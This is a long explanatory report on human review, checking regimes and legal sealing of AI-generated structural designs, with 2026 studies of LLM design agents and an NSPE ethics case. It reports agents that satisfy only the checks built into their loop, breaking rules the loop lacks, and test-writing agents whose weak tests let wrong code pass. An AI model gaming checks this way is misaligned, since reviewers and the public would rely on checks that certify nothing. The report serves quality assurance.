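# Human review of AI-generated structural designs: accountability and quality assurance

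## How a structural design is made, checked and signed

Structural engineering is concerned with making buildings and bridges strong and stiff enough to stand. Before construction, someone has to decide what loads a structure must carry, which beams, columns and walls will carry them, and how large each must be. In the United States and many other countries, a licensed engineer must take responsibility for these decisions. AI systems built on large language models (programs trained to produce text and computer code) have recently begun to do part of this work and, in research settings, much of it. An AI-generated design is a structural model, calculation or drawing whose main choices were made by an AI system, whether or not a person later changed it. A licensed engineer then reviews, adjusts and signs it. The value of that review depends first on how engineers design and check without AI,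 because current review rules and habits developed around human designers.

### From the brief to the drawings

A structural design starts from a brief, such as a four-storey office building on a given site. The engineer first works out the loads. Dead load is the weight of the building itself, and live load is the weight of people, furniture and anything else that comes and goes. Snow, wind, soil and earthquakes add further loads. Building codes set most of the figures, but the engineer still has to decide how to apply them. The International Building Code, a model code that American states and cities adopt, sets the live load on an office floor at 50 pounds per square foot (about 2.4 kN/m²). Kimball (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Structural Plan Review*, a course for permit-office staff, gives the example of a ground-floor column that supports 900 square feet of every level above it.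 The code lets the designer halve the live load on that column to 25 pounds per square foot, but it rules out such reductions for some uses of a floor. The engineer then multiplies the loads by safety factors and adds them up in prescribed combinations, such as 1.2 times the dead load plus 1.6 times the live load.

Every load on a building has to reach the ground, and engineers call its route the load path. A person's weight passes from the floor to a joist, then to a beam and perhaps a larger girder, and down a column to the foundation. Sideways forces from wind and earthquakes travel through the floors into stiff walls or braced frames, and then down. The International Building Code requires a complete load path, but it is easy to draw one with a gap and not notice. One of Kimball's sample review comments concerns concrete wall panels that are connected to the floor slab but not to the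 footing beneath. The slab would have to pass the wall's forces into the soil, so the reviewer asks for calculations showing that it can.

For most frames the engineer next builds a computer model, usually by the finite element method, which divides a structure into small pieces of known behaviour and solves for them together. engineers.scot's *Modelling process* breaks this into stages. The engineer reduces the full design information to an engineering model, which keeps only the features that matter for the assessment, and then turns that into an analysis model, which is the mathematics and data for the software. The computer returns a raw solution, and the accepted output is the part that someone has assessed and approved. Each stage involves decisions, such as whether to treat a bolted joint as a hinge or as rigid. The work is also slow. According to *A Novel Multi-Agent Architecture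 to Reduce Hallucinations of Large Language Models* (2026), a realistic model can take hundreds to thousands of steps to build, which is a large part of why researchers want to automate it.

The solution gives the forces in each member. The engineer picks sizes, checks them against the code's limits on strength, sag and sway, and then repeats the analysis, because a heavier beam adds load. Next, the engineer designs the connections, which are the bolts, welds and anchors that transfer load from one member to the next. Kimball emphasizes connections in two slide headings. The drawings come last. The contractor builds from them and may never see the calculations, so a correct result has no effect on the building unless it reaches the drawings.

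### Who checks, and who signs

Stewart and Melchers wrote in *Checking Models in Structural Design* (1989) that human error at the design stage causes a large proportion of structural failures, and that adequate checking could have prevented many of them. Their surveys covered the forms of checking that offices still use. In a self-check, designers review their own work. In a detailed check, another engineer goes through the designer's calculations line by line. An overview check is a quick judgement of whether the results look reasonable. An independent check is done by someone who did not make the design, and it is strongest when that person builds a separate model on separate assumptions. These forms overlap. For example, a colleague's detailed check is independent in that a different person does it, but it relies entirely on the designer's model. A check's detection rate, which researchers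 have tried to measure, is the share of the errors present that it finds.

In an ordinary office, the designer checks their own work, then a more experienced colleague checks it. The depth of the second check varies a good deal. On the *Calculation model design and check certificate* from the Institution of Structural Engineers (IStructE), the checking engineer declares one of four levels of checking, so a signature can represent very different amounts of work. The lightest level confirms that the designer performed all the required analyses. The next three are, in order, spot checks on critical elements, a basic review for failures that could bring the structure down, and a full check of every element.

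The engineer of record, who is above the designer and checker, is the licensed engineer who takes legal responsibility for the structure's design. California Business and Professions Code's *Section 6735* (2023) requires a licensed civil engineer to prepare the plans and calculations or have "responsible charge" of them, which means direct control and personal supervision of the work. That engineer puts a seal on the final documents to certify them and accept responsibility for them. On a large project, the engineer of record draws few of the sheets. Some parts of the structure may come later from other firms, and City of Long Beach's *Plan Review Checklist* (2024) asks for a note that the responsible professional has found these parts in "general conformance" with the building's design. Engineers were therefore signing other people's work long before AI, though mostly the work of people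 they could direct or question.

Some structures also get an outside checker. For British trunk roads, National Highways' *Technical approval of highway structures* (2025, February edition) sorts structures into categories by the consequences of failure, the complexity of the design and whole-life cost. A colleague from the same team may check categories 0 and 1. Category 2 must be checked by a separate team, which may be in the same firm, and category 3 by a separate organisation. The checker's models must be independent of the designer's. The designer and checker may compare results as they go, but they may not exchange calculation sheets. For buildings, *Checking regime for permanent building works* (Dundar, 2026) sets out categories of checking with a similar emphasis on risk and proportion.

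In categories 1 to 3, the highway designer and checker normally share a document that records the design criteria, which both sign beforehand. An error in that document can affect both sets of calculations. Engineers call this a common-mode error, meaning that the designer and checker miss it for the same reason.

The permit office checks the design last, and its check is narrower than the public might suppose. In Washington State, the WABO/SEAW Liaison Committee of building officials and structural engineers has agreed on what the check should cover. Under its *Guideline* (2020), reviewers verify "substantial compliance" with the code. They use the calculations to help them read the plans, and checking the arithmetic is not necessarily their main concern. If a reviewer disagrees with the engineer and the engineer has a reasonable explanation, the reviewer should defer, because the engineer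 carries the liability. Kimball tells reviewers that they spend "a few hours" on a submission that took the design team many late nights.

A few hours can still be enough to catch a gross error. Kimball shows one that a reviewer could spot without a calculation. The drawings for a real project relied on strips of timber wall seven inches wide to resist sideways load, but the standard requires at least two feet.

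Elsewhere, the public check can be stricter or much lighter. California puts public schools through a thorough state review. In Phoenix, professionals can certify their own plans with the help of a structural peer reviewer, and projects outside the automatic-audit group have a 10% chance of an audit, according to Blidy and Proczka's *Self-Certification Training*. ABCB's *Independent third party review* notes that some Australian building surveyors rely on the designer's own certificate even for complex and high-risk buildings. On many projects, then, nobody outside the design firm checks the calculations closely.

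### A beam with the wrong ends

For example, a beam might span 8 m and carry a design load of 10 kN per metre. The bending moment, a measure of how hard the load bends the beam at a given point, governs the beam's size. If the ends can rotate on their supports, each support pushes up with half the load, 40 kN. At midspan, this force acts at a distance of 4 m and produces a moment of 160 kNm. The 40 kN of load on the same half of the beam is centred 2 m from midspan and produces 80 kNm in the opposite direction. This leaves 80 kNm, the largest moment anywhere in the beam. The formula for this case is wL²/8, where w is the load per metre and L is the span.

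If the ends are instead fixed so that they cannot rotate, the supports bend the beam back against the load. The peak bending moment moves to the ends and falls to wL²/12, or 53.3 kNm, with only 26.7 kNm at midspan.

If the model fixes the ends of a beam that can rotate in reality, the designer will choose a beam for 53.3 kNm when the actual moment is 80 kNm. A steel beam that just meets the lower figure has two thirds of the strength it needs. This shortfall is a factor of 1.5, about the same as the margin provided by the load factors of 1.2 and 1.6, so the beam might stand for years with most of its margin gone. A concrete beam could have a larger shortfall, since the designer would size its midspan reinforcement for 26.7 kNm, a third of the actual moment.

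This is an ordinary mistake, since common frame software joins members rigidly unless the user releases them. Lockhart (2026), in *Calculation models*, gives an unconsidered boundary condition as an example of how structural failures begin, and warns about default settings. Once the mistake is in the model, the later steps are consistent with it. The software solves the equations correctly, the chosen section's capacity exceeds the calculated moment, the code check passes, and the drawings show the chosen section. A reviewer who starts from 53.3 kNm and checks only the arithmetic will pass the beam.

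*What is the need for verification, validation and quality assurance* defines verification as showing that the mathematics is correct, and validation as showing that the idealisation of the physics is correct. The beam passes verification but fails validation, because the calculation was done correctly but was the wrong one to do.

Some checks catch this error better than others. A self-check is weak because a designer who assumed fixed ends the first time will probably assume them again. A detailed check works only if the checker examines the support assumptions behind the calculation and compares the model with the drawings. If the drawings show a light bolted joint, the end will rotate. If they show a rigid joint attached to something stiff, 53.3 kNm is correct. The fault is a mismatch between the model and the building, so the checker can't find it from either document alone.

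An overview check may work better than the longer detailed one. STRUCTURE magazine's *Quick Methods for Finding Errors* (2014) drew ten quick checks from interviews with 35 practising engineers, and listed the idealisation of the real structure first among its four classes of error. The magazine's *Error Checking and the Black Box* advises doing rough hand calculations before running the software, so that the engineer knows roughly what answer to expect. Here wL²/8 takes ten seconds to work out and gives 80. The sag is another clue, because a beam with ends free to rotate sags five times as far as the same beam with fixed ends. An independent checker building a separate model would have to decide again how the ends are held, and would probably catch the error unless the same software default or a shared design document led both engineers to the same choice.

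### When an AI makes the design

Structural engineers vary widely in how much of a design they leave to AI. The most cautious use is as a calculation aid. IStructE's *Calculation models*, a companion guide on language models, advises engineers to ask for one thing at a time, such as the formula for the shear capacity of a column with its clause number, then to confirm that the clause exists and do the calculation themselves. The guide's criticism of the models' arithmetic is based on an example from June 2025 and is now dated, partly because newer systems write code and use analysis software for the calculations. When AI is used only as a calculation aid, the engineer still makes every choice, so the result is not an AI-generated design.

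An AI can also work as a drafter under an engineer's direction. The engineer decides on the structure and describes it step by step, and the AI turns the description into a model or a drawing. *Automating Structural Analysis Across Multiple Software Platforms Using Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that could do the modelling. One agent (a language model with a set task) extracts the key parameters from the user's input. Others plan the construction, place the joints and members, and assign the loads. A second group of agents writes the commands for one of three analysis programs. The engineer has made only the choices stated in the description. If it leaves out whether a beam's ends can rotate, the AI system or the analysis program has to fill in that detail, and the error in the last example can occur without any person having made it.

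A design agent goes furthest, taking a brief and returning a finished design. *Vibe Building* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes one that accepts text, sketches or photographs. It chooses the system that resists wind and earthquake, the number of cores and walls, the concrete grade, and the sizes of beams and columns. The AI therefore makes main design choices, but it does not choose the connections, so its output falls well short of a permit package. In tests with four language models, the average time per case ranged from 1.6 to 4.5 minutes.

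At that speed, an AI agent can produce designs much faster than engineers can review them. With the fastest of the four models, the agent of Jiang and colleagues produced about 34 designs an hour that met its code checks. A reviewer who spent three hours on each would need about 100 hours for that one hour's output. ENR's *Book Stresses Stopping to Think* (2002) reported an earlier form of this worry, that slow manual methods had given designers time to rethink the basis of their models and fast software took that time away. Part of the checking also gets faster. Jiang and colleagues use a physics engine, not a language model, to determine whether a design passes, and it does so within those same minutes. This speeds up verification, but it helps validation much less, because an engine given a beam with fixed ends will correctly calculate 53.3 kNm even if the real beam's ends are not fixed.

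When AI generates the design, the engineer of record's job also changes from directing the design to checking a finished one. If the engineer approves it without examining it closely enough to find serious errors, that is a rubber-stamp review, and sealing such work is plan stamping. The design also no longer gets a self-check by a designer who knows where the doubtful spots are, which leaves only a check by someone who did not design it.

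Professional bodies mostly compare AI to junior staff. NCSEA, the American council of structural engineers' associations, likens an AI's mistake to one by an intern or junior engineer, and IStructE tells checkers to treat a language model's work as a graduate's. The comparison makes clear who is responsible, but it is less helpful for deciding how to check the work, because the same IStructE guide describes the models as overconfident and unlikely to ask for help, which would be weaknesses in a graduate. IStructE also adds a precaution that doesn't apply to graduates' work. For category 2 and 3 checks, the checker should not use a tool built on the same underlying model as the designer's, because both tools may miss the same errors.

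When AI generates a design, there is no longer a person who made the choices and can explain them. The European codes assume that "appropriately qualified and experienced personnel" make the design (UNI, *Scope of FprEN 1990*), and the permit office relies on the same assumption whenever it defers to an engineer's judgement. In an example from the Washington committee, a reviewer asks whether the designer of a squat concrete building allowed for twisting in an earthquake. One acceptable reply is a short calculation showing that the twist adds 5.9% to the shear in walls that have ample spare capacity. Another is that the engineer considered the rule, and that a detailed analysis of a similar building had called for no changes. Citing thirty years' experience alone is not acceptable. An engineer who has sealed an AI-generated design can still give the first reply by doing the calculation, but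 the second would be true only if the engineer had considered the question before the reviewer asked it.

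## AI systems that design structures, and the errors they leave

A reviewer who knows which mistakes a design system tends to make can focus on finding them. Several research groups tested structural design agents in 2026 and published enough detail to show where the agents go wrong. An agent may analyse a structure that differs from the one in the brief, or produce a design that fails a check nobody built into the system. These errors are more common than arithmetic mistakes, which are rare because ordinary analysis software does the calculations.

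### How a design agent works

Most of these agents work in a loop. Suppose a brief asks for a three-storey steel frame with given spans and loads. The language model extracts the facts it needs and, in the better systems, prompts the user for any that are missing. It then writes a structural model as a structured list of joints and their coordinates, the members connecting them, sections, materials, supports and loads. An ordinary program checks the list for gaps, such as a member attached to a joint that does not exist. If it finds none, the agent sends the model to an analysis program, often OpenSees, which researchers developed for earthquake engineering. The analysis program calculates forces and displacements, and more ordinary software compares these with the limits in the building code. The language model uses the list of violations to revise the design, and the cycle repeats until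 no violations remain or the agent reaches its limit on attempts.

The language model, then, makes the choices, and conventional software produces the numbers. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026) apply this division strictly in *Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework*. Their agent estimates the probability that a structural component will fail. Only a solver can supply that probability, and if the solver crashes, the agent reports a failure and gives no number. The user confirms or corrects the main decisions. Jeon and colleagues list 18 other language-model tools for engineering, 14 of which run code to get their answers. One of the other four does foundation design calculations without running code, so a reviewer would have to be much more suspicious of its arithmetic.

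In August 2026, Luo, Lin and colleagues tested how much the feedback loop contributes to code compliance in *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design*. They used 44 small cases (beams, trusses, and frames of two to four storeys). A single prompt, a single agent with tools, and a team of five agents without feedback each met the code in 56.8% of runs, so extra agents and tools did not improve compliance on their own. When the same five agents received a list of violations and could try again, the figure rose to 98.6%. The feedback could include, for example, a deflection 21% over the limit, with instructions to use a deeper section or stronger material and not to shrink the section. The designs made with feedback also used about 6% less material, because the agents without it had made some members much bigger than necessary.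 Even so, every truss and frame designed by the agents without feedback breached the code.

About six of the 440 runs with feedback still ended in violation. All involved frames with a poor initial layout, which the loop could not fix because it can resize members but cannot add or move them. The system stopped after ten rounds, marked the design as failed and listed the remaining problems, so a reviewer can easily deal with this kind of failure.

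A misread brief is harder to deal with because the code check may find no violation. Luo and colleagues report that language models confuse a beam's span with its total length, or get the direction of a load wrong. As a safeguard, the system draws the structural model before the analysis and asks the user to confirm it. In the experiments, however, a script gave default answers to these requests, so the 98.6% does not measure whether a person would notice a wrong span in the drawing. The tests also covered only flat structures that behave elastically, meaning they spring back when the load is removed.

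### Models that run but do not match the brief

*StructureClaw* (Qin, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested for this problem directly. The paper, published in July, presents an agent and 150 test scenarios, half in English and half in Chinese. Fifty scenarios give a complete written brief for a beam, column, truss or frame. In another fifty, information is missing, contradictory or impossible. The last fifty ask the agent to rebuild a structural model from an image or a CAD file. Nine language models attempted each written scenario three times.

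The agent worked on the complete briefs in two modes, with 1,350 runs in each. With generic guidance, it had general instructions for structural modelling and the requested analysis. In the full workflow, it could also pick specialised instructions, for example for steel frames, and the system set stricter requirements for each step's output. A model counted as correct only if it matched a reference model joint by joint and member by member. Joints had to lie within 5 cm of their reference positions, supports had to prevent movement in the same directions, and loads and section properties had to agree within 5%.

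| Result of the run | Generic guidance | Full workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Produced a model file | 87.0% | 93.7% |
| Completed an analysis | 63.4% | 92.3% |
| Matched the reference structure | 25.0% | 84.1% |
| Matched the reference results | 24.4% | 83.6% |
| Passed every required check | 22.0% | 82.9% |

With generic guidance, 856 runs completed an analysis, but only 337 had a model that matched the reference. At least 519 runs, or six in ten of those that completed an analysis, produced forces and displacements for a structure that differed from the reference, and a reader could not tell this from the numbers alone. When the model was right, the results were almost always right too, in 329 of 337 runs with generic guidance and 1,128 of 1,136 in the full workflow.

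Some of the mismatches were probably not mistakes. An engineer can model the same frame in several acceptable ways, for example by dividing a beam into two pieces, but strict matching counts any version that differs from the reference as wrong. The 25.0% may therefore be too harsh. Part of the improvement in the full workflow may also come from instructions that lead the agent to model frames the way the reference does. The two modes differ in several ways, and Qin and colleagues do not claim to know which difference helped most.

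The agents were also inconsistent. The 82.9% is an average over single attempts. Each language model tried each scenario three times, and only 67.3% of these pairings succeeded every time. Another 26.9% succeeded once or twice, so the same model with the same brief produced both acceptable and unacceptable results, although the researchers had used the least random setting. An engineer who has checked one output therefore has limited grounds for trusting the next, even on an identical job. Running the agent several times and comparing the results would expose some of these errors, but not those that recur every time.

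When briefs were incomplete, the agents in this system asked for clarification in 95.8% of the cases that called for it, and they held back from running an analysis in 97.9% of the cases where they should have. IStructE's guide, by contrast, describes language models as unlikely to ask for help. The workflow includes explicit instructions on when to stop and ask, so a general chatbot may do worse.

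The full workflow's success rate varied with the language model: 97.3% of runs with GLM-5.2, 91.3% with GPT-5.5, 86.7% with Claude Opus 4.8 and 50.0% with MiniMax-M3. Stronger models have come out since July and would probably succeed more often.

### Reading and changing drawings

Engineers often receive a drawing without a usable computer model. When Qin and colleagues' agents started from an image or a CAD file, they succeeded in 53.2% of runs. The agents recognised the type of structure in about 80% of cases but built a fully matching model in only 53.5%. Recognising a portal frame is much easier than working out every support, section and load from the symbols on a drawing.

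More recent models read drawings well. *CivilCADBench* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of them in November on construction drawings from real bridge and tunnel projects. The questions required matching a printed value to the right object, such as a dimension to the two points it measures. The best model scored over 93% on these questions and 91% on redrawing a printed page as an editable file.

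In tests by Zheng and colleagues, the best score for designing a changed sheet was 48%, measured as the share of changed values that the agent wrote correctly. In one such task, the agent receives a drawing set that includes a bridge approach slab 325 cm wide and has to produce the sheet for a slab 350 cm wide. The extra width changes only the number of reinforcing bars, the lengths of some of them and several rows of the bar schedule. There were only 19 of these tasks, so the percentage is rough, but errors of this kind would be hard for a reviewer to spot because most of the sheet is a faithful copy of a good drawing, with the wrong values scattered among the right ones. Skill at reading drawings was a poor predictor of skill at producing them.

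### Designs that pass only the checks in the loop

Jiang and colleagues' agent designs whole concrete buildings, and its tests show what happens when a design that passes one set of checks is subjected to another. Their benchmark contains 3,577 buildings under six families of design codes, some synthetic and others based on published descriptions or real buildings. The main comparison used 130 buildings where enlarging the columns and beams was not enough, and the agent also had to add walls or a core, the stiff shaft that usually surrounds lifts and stairs.

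In this agent, the language model proposes an initial arrangement of cores and walls. A search program then looks for the smallest column size that passes, in steps of 50 mm. It tests the largest size allowed, 2.5 m square, and if that passes, it repeatedly halves the range of sizes. If even the largest column fails, the language model picks one change, such as adding a wall or altering the shape of the core, based on which limits the building violates. The agent can run up to 15 analyses. It then either returns a design that the physics engine has passed or reports that it could not find one.

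The researchers then put each returned design through three checks that the loop had never used. One simulated a recorded earthquake, one simulated a varying wind, and one tested whether the beams had permissible proportions. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the language model, 91% of designs passed the checks in the loop, but only 36% passed both those and the three new checks.

The earthquake and wind checks account for part of the drop. Inside the loop, the engine mostly uses simplified methods that replace an earthquake with equivalent steady forces, because a full simulation takes ten to a hundred times as long. About two thirds of the designs that passed in the loop also passed the simulated earthquake, and about three quarters passed the wind check.

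Beam proportions caused the largest loss, as only half of the passing designs met the rule in Chinese codes that a beam's clear span must be at least four times its depth. In the agent's standard template, a beam's depth is 0.8 times the column width, so thicker columns make the beams deeper and their clear spans shorter. For example, if columns 1.45 m wide stand 6 m apart between centres, the clear span is 4.55 m and the beam is 1.16 m deep, a ratio of 3.9, which is below the minimum of four. The search often produces such designs because it enlarges the columns before the language model can add a wall.

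Jiang and colleagues then built the rule into the loop. The share of designs that passed the checks in the loop fell from 91% to 62%, and the share that passed every check rose from 36% to 45%. About a third of the original passes had therefore depended on breaking that rule. The fix was easy once someone had noticed the problem, but an agent that searches for the cheapest passing design will tend to break any rule the loop still lacks.

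Even the 45% covers only a short list of checks. The limits in the loop mostly concern the building as a whole, such as how far it sways, how much it twists and how its stiffness compares with its weight. The test software did not provide the forces in individual members, so it could not apply the usual limit on compression in columns. The agent does not choose reinforcement or connections. The earthquake and wind simulations treat the building as elastic and use the same physical model as the loop, so a wrong assumption in that model would be a common-mode error, affecting all the checks. When the agent worked from a photograph or sketch, the engine still checked the design against the building's true dimensions, so the scores leave out mistakes in reading the picture. Jiang and colleagues call the designs schematic and say that no licensed engineer has reviewed them.

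The language model itself also contributed less than one might expect. On a separate set of 59 easier buildings, a plain search program with no language model found acceptable designs as often as the agent did. The agent needed fewer analyses, and its designs did much better in the wind simulation but used about 6% more concrete.

### When a language model decides whether a design passes

The same researchers also replaced the physics engine's verdict with that of a language model, which received the brief, the code limits and the dimensions of the design, but no analysis results. In 180 attempts it accepted 89 designs, and the physics engine found that 52 of these (58.43%) did not comply. A stronger language model accepted 72, of which 41 did not comply. When the physics engine gave the verdict, the loop produced 140 compliant designs from the same 180 attempts. The language model's mistaken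 verdicts also led the agent to spend over 40% of its analyses on repairs that addressed the wrong problem.

This experiment is good evidence that nobody should accept a building because a language model judges its dimensions reasonable. It is weaker evidence about language models that can run an analysis themselves. The study included four general-purpose coding agents that could call the same physics engine and decide when to submit a design. Their results depended heavily on the underlying language model. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, passed the basic checks in 83% of cases with GLM 5.2 Fast and in 14% with Qwen3.8-Flash, while the agent with the fixed engine verdict stayed between 77% and 91% across all four models tested. With GLM 5.2 Fast, however, Anthropic's Claude Code passed in 87% of cases, compared with 77% for the agent with the fixed verdict. A capable model with access to the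 physics engine can evidently do well without a fixed verdict, but the fixed verdict makes the result less dependent on which model a firm uses.

Newer models still have trouble writing tests for their own work. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, on 17 tasks in writing finite element code. The best model got 87.1% right in one pass. Six of the models then ran, tested and revised their code, and the paper examines 249 runs in which the agent finished and submitted wrong code. In 73.1% of these, the agent's tests did not cover enough of the task, and in 70.3% the agent relied on general consistency checks, which wrong code can pass. In 28.5%, the tests contained the same error as the code. For example, an agent that misunderstands how a plate bends may build that misunderstanding into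 both the program and the expected answer.

Separating code writing from testing appeared to help. The best ordinary arrangement had a 78.8% chance of succeeding in all three attempts, while an exploratory version with one agent to write the code and another to test it reached 88.8%. The model that wrote the best code was a mediocre tester. Its tests accepted correct code and rejected faulty code only 49.9% of the time, against 82.6% for the best tester. A firm choosing an AI tool to check designs should therefore not assume that the best design tool will be the best checker. These tasks involve writing the analysis software itself, so the figures do not apply directly to agents that use an established program, but a shared misunderstanding can arise in either case.

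### Which errors a reviewer can see

The errors in these studies differ in how much work a reviewer must do to find them. Missing or broken outputs are the easiest to find. In the full workflow of Qin and colleagues, 231 runs failed, and in 85 of them the first failure was that the agent had not produced an adequate model. Such a design would be unlikely to reach a reviewer.

Arithmetic errors are also easy to find, since a reviewer can redo the sum, but they were rare in the analyses. Only eight of the 231 failed runs had the right structure and the wrong numerical results, so checking an agent's analysis line by line will mostly confirm that the arithmetic is correct. Drawings deserve more of this checking. When the agents tested by Zheng and colleagues changed a sheet, they had to work out new bar counts and lengths themselves, and they often made arithmetic errors.

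A reviewer who knows what to look for can spot unbuildable details in a drawing. Checking a beam's clear span against its depth takes a few seconds and would often catch an error. On the set of 59 easier buildings, between 43% and 72% of the otherwise acceptable designs broke the span-to-depth rule, depending on the system. But a reviewer can only check details that the design includes. If the agent has chosen a column size and left the reinforcement to someone else, the reviewer can't tell from the drawing or the calculation whether the bars will fit.

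Wrong geometry and wrong supports, such as the wrongly fixed ends of the earlier beam, are harder to see because the reviewer has to compare the model with the brief and the drawings. A mismatch with the reference structure was the most common first failure in the work of Qin and colleagues, accounting for 127 of the 231 failures in the full workflow and 838 of 1,053 with generic guidance. Some of these mismatches were harmless differences in modelling, but comparing the model with the brief and the drawings still looks like a better use of a reviewer's time than checking the arithmetic.

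Omitted loads and checks are the hardest errors to notice, because nothing on the page looks wrong. In Jiang and colleagues' benchmark, for example, if the researchers could not find a code's limit for some quantity, they recorded that check as unevaluated and left it out of the score. They disclose this, and it is reasonable for a benchmark. In an office, however, a report that lists twelve passed checks looks much the same whether the code requires twelve or fifteen. The reviewer needs an independent list of the loads and checks the building requires, ideally written before opening the agent's report. It is still unclear how often agents omit loads, because Qin and colleagues count missing loads together with wrong geometry and supports.

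### What firms use in 2026

The agents described so far come from research groups, and most firms use AI for less ambitious tasks. Unanet (2026), which sells software to architecture, engineering and construction firms, surveyed about 300 leaders of such firms in the United States. It found that 75% of the firms used AI, up by roughly 20 percentage points in a year, but mostly for marketing and winning new business. Only 29% had high confidence in the data their AI tools relied on. In October, Building Design + Construction's *AI paradox* (2026) reported that the few firms that had adopted AI on a large scale were making substantial savings. Cost, a lack of skills and resistance to change were holding the others back.

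Firms that design manufactured products seem to be further ahead in using AI. SimScale's *Engineering AI Is Redefining Product Design* (2026) surveyed 350 engineering leaders in the United States, Britain and Germany and found that between 67% and 76% of organisations used AI assistants at each major stage of development, while about 10% had deployed fully autonomous agents. Teams with AI also produced nearly four times as many design variants per programme, and each variant has to be assessed. SimScale sells AI simulation software, so it has an interest in showing rapid adoption. Product design also differs from structural design in that a maker of pumps or car parts can usually test a prototype, while the designer of a building cannot.

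None of these surveys reports how many AI-generated structural designs engineers have reviewed and sealed. The closest figures are from SimScale's survey and concern design gates, the reviews a product must pass before work continues. In that survey, 87% of organisations said they had the governance in place to let AI make the pass-or-fail decision on its own, and 8% said they routinely did so.

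## What an engineer's seal certifies when an AI made the design

For many buildings, a firm cannot leave the final decision to software, because the permit office expects a licensed engineer's seal on the drawings. Under the Texas Administrative Code's *Sealing Procedures*, the seal is meant to assure users that the named engineer performed or directly supervised the work, and to show which part of the work is that engineer's. The engineer takes full professional responsibility, but the rule defines the seal by who did the work, not by whether the result is safe. People infer that a building is safe because a competent person made the design decisions. That inference is weaker when an AI system made most of them and the engineer saw them afterwards.

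The ethics board of the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) has ruled on a case of this kind, as NSPE's *PE Matters* (2025) announced in September. The case concerns groundwater works rather than a building, but the board applied the general rules on sealing, which also cover structural engineers.

### The groundwater case

NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice* (Case 24-2) describes "Engineer A", a licensed environmental engineer with several years' experience. A client wanted a report on a groundwater contaminant, as well as plans and specifications for changes to the groundwater infrastructure at a site Engineer A had been observing for over a year. Engineer A was technically strong but less confident as a writer, and the supervisor who used to review the drafts had recently retired. Engineer A used AI software for both jobs. The drafting tool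 was new to the market, and Engineer A had not used it before.

For the report, Engineer A entered the client's information, refined the prompts a few times and received a first draft. Engineer A then checked the key facts against journal articles, searched for existing text that matched the wording, and made small changes. For the plans, the AI tool produced basic layouts and technical specifications, which Engineer A reviewed only briefly and adjusted in places to suit the site. Engineer A did not mention AI in either document.

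The client thought the report read as if two people had written it, but was otherwise satisfied with it. The plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked key safety features that local regulations required. The client noticed these faults and sent the plans back.

The board ruled that using AI for the report was partly ethical and partly unethical. Engineer A knew the subject and had checked the draft about as thoroughly as an intern's, so the report remained under the engineer's direction and control. But the engineer had put the client's private information into an open tool without permission, which the board considered the same as making it public. The report also lacked the necessary technical citations.

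The board ruled that using an AI drafting tool for the plans was not unethical in itself, but that Engineer A acted unethically by sealing the output without keeping responsible charge of the tool and what it produced. The board expected an engineer to set guidelines and constraints for the solution, challenge the tool's output, and accept it only after understanding it. It also ruled that Engineer A had no duty to tell the client about the AI unless their contract required it.

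The board had ruled similarly on earlier software. In Case 90-6, it found that engineers could seal documents made with computer-assisted drafting and design, whether they had prepared the documents themselves or directed others who did. The introduction to that case described AI as the next step and warned that engineers might use such tools as a crutch. In Case 98-3, an engineer with no experience in highway design bought a CD-ROM whose advertisement promised that anyone could design a highway by clicking on "Highways", and then began offering design services in that field. The board found this unethical because the engineer was not competent to do the work.

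Case 98-3 does not settle the matter because Engineer A was competent. Case 90-6 doesn't settle it either, because an engineer using drafting software still made the main choices. The ruling on the plans in Case 24-2 was fairly easy because the review was cursory and the client could see the faults. The board did not have to decide what would have followed if Engineer A had spent a week reviewing the finished plans and corrected every error, which is the harder question for a structural engineer who takes review seriously.

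### Whether a reviewer can be in responsible charge

On a strict reading of the rules, even a week of review would not be enough. The argument runs as follows:

1. An engineer may seal only work of which they had responsible charge.
2. Reviewing documents after someone else has prepared them, without involvement in the design, is not responsible charge.
3. An engineer who only reviews a finished AI-generated design was not involved in designing it.

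It follows that this engineer may not seal the design, however good the review.

Responsible charge is a well-established requirement in state law, but it has exceptions. Texas lets engineers seal standards and general guideline specifications that they have reviewed and selected, but that exception would not cover a design for a particular building. Alabama's rules, as reproduced in the ABA Forum on Construction Law's *50-State Survey of Licensed Design Professional's Stamping and Sealing Obligations* (2018), let an engineer seal another licensed professional's documents after reviewing them in enough depth to assume responsibility for them. A Utah statute reproduced by CounselStack similarly provides for a thorough review of work that another licensed engineer or architect prepared in part.

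Under these exceptions for other people's designs, a second licensed professional made the decisions, and a licensing board can question or discipline that person. An AI system holds no licence. NSPE has proposed that people who develop or oversee AI systems with a direct effect on public safety should meet the same standards as licensed engineers. Even a licensed developer, however, would have built the tool without deciding anything about the particular building, so it is hard to see how the exceptions could apply.

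A more useful comparison is another Alabama rule, which lets a successor take responsible charge if the engineer in charge becomes unavailable or a standard plan needs adapting to a site. The successor must perform all the professional services, including compiling a complete design file with calculations and code research and making any necessary changes, but need not redo the drafting. By analogy, an engineer could keep an AI's drawings after redoing the engineering behind them, though Alabama did not write the rule for AI. Redoing the engineering would be a sound basis for a seal, but it would take up much of the time the AI had saved.

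NSPE, a professional society, claims in a position statement that late review is not responsible charge. It describes an engineer in responsible charge as actively engaged "from conception to completion". This definition is not law, but some states have similar rules. Alabama treats documents as prepared under an engineer's responsible charge only if they meet four conditions. The client must have made the request to the engineer or the engineer's firm. The engineer must have supervised the preparation and had input before completion, must have reviewed the final documents, and must have had the authority to make any necessary changes and used it. Someone who first sees a design when it is finished fails the condition about input, whatever they do afterwards.

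Other states may be more lenient. NSPE's *Equipment Design Certification* (Case 20-6) concerns a new piece of equipment with electrical, mechanical and structural parts. An engineer whose firm specialised in electrical work appeared on the state's paperwork as the responsible professional, but the manager of a public building, who had followed the design, had not known of any earlier involvement by the engineer. The ethics board said it knew too little about the engineer's role to decide whether the signature was proper. It added that some state boards let engineers seal documents they have "critically examined and evaluated". Under that wording, review could be enough to seal an AI-generated design, although the boards that accept it probably had human designers in mind.

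The ethics board's standard has also changed. Case 64-7, from 1964, concerned a state health department where assistants signed the district engineer's name on plans the engineer had never seen. The board held that engineers could sign their subordinates' work if they were familiar with it and had checked it, which is much less than engagement from conception to completion. If an assistant had reviewed the plans alone, only the assistant should sign.

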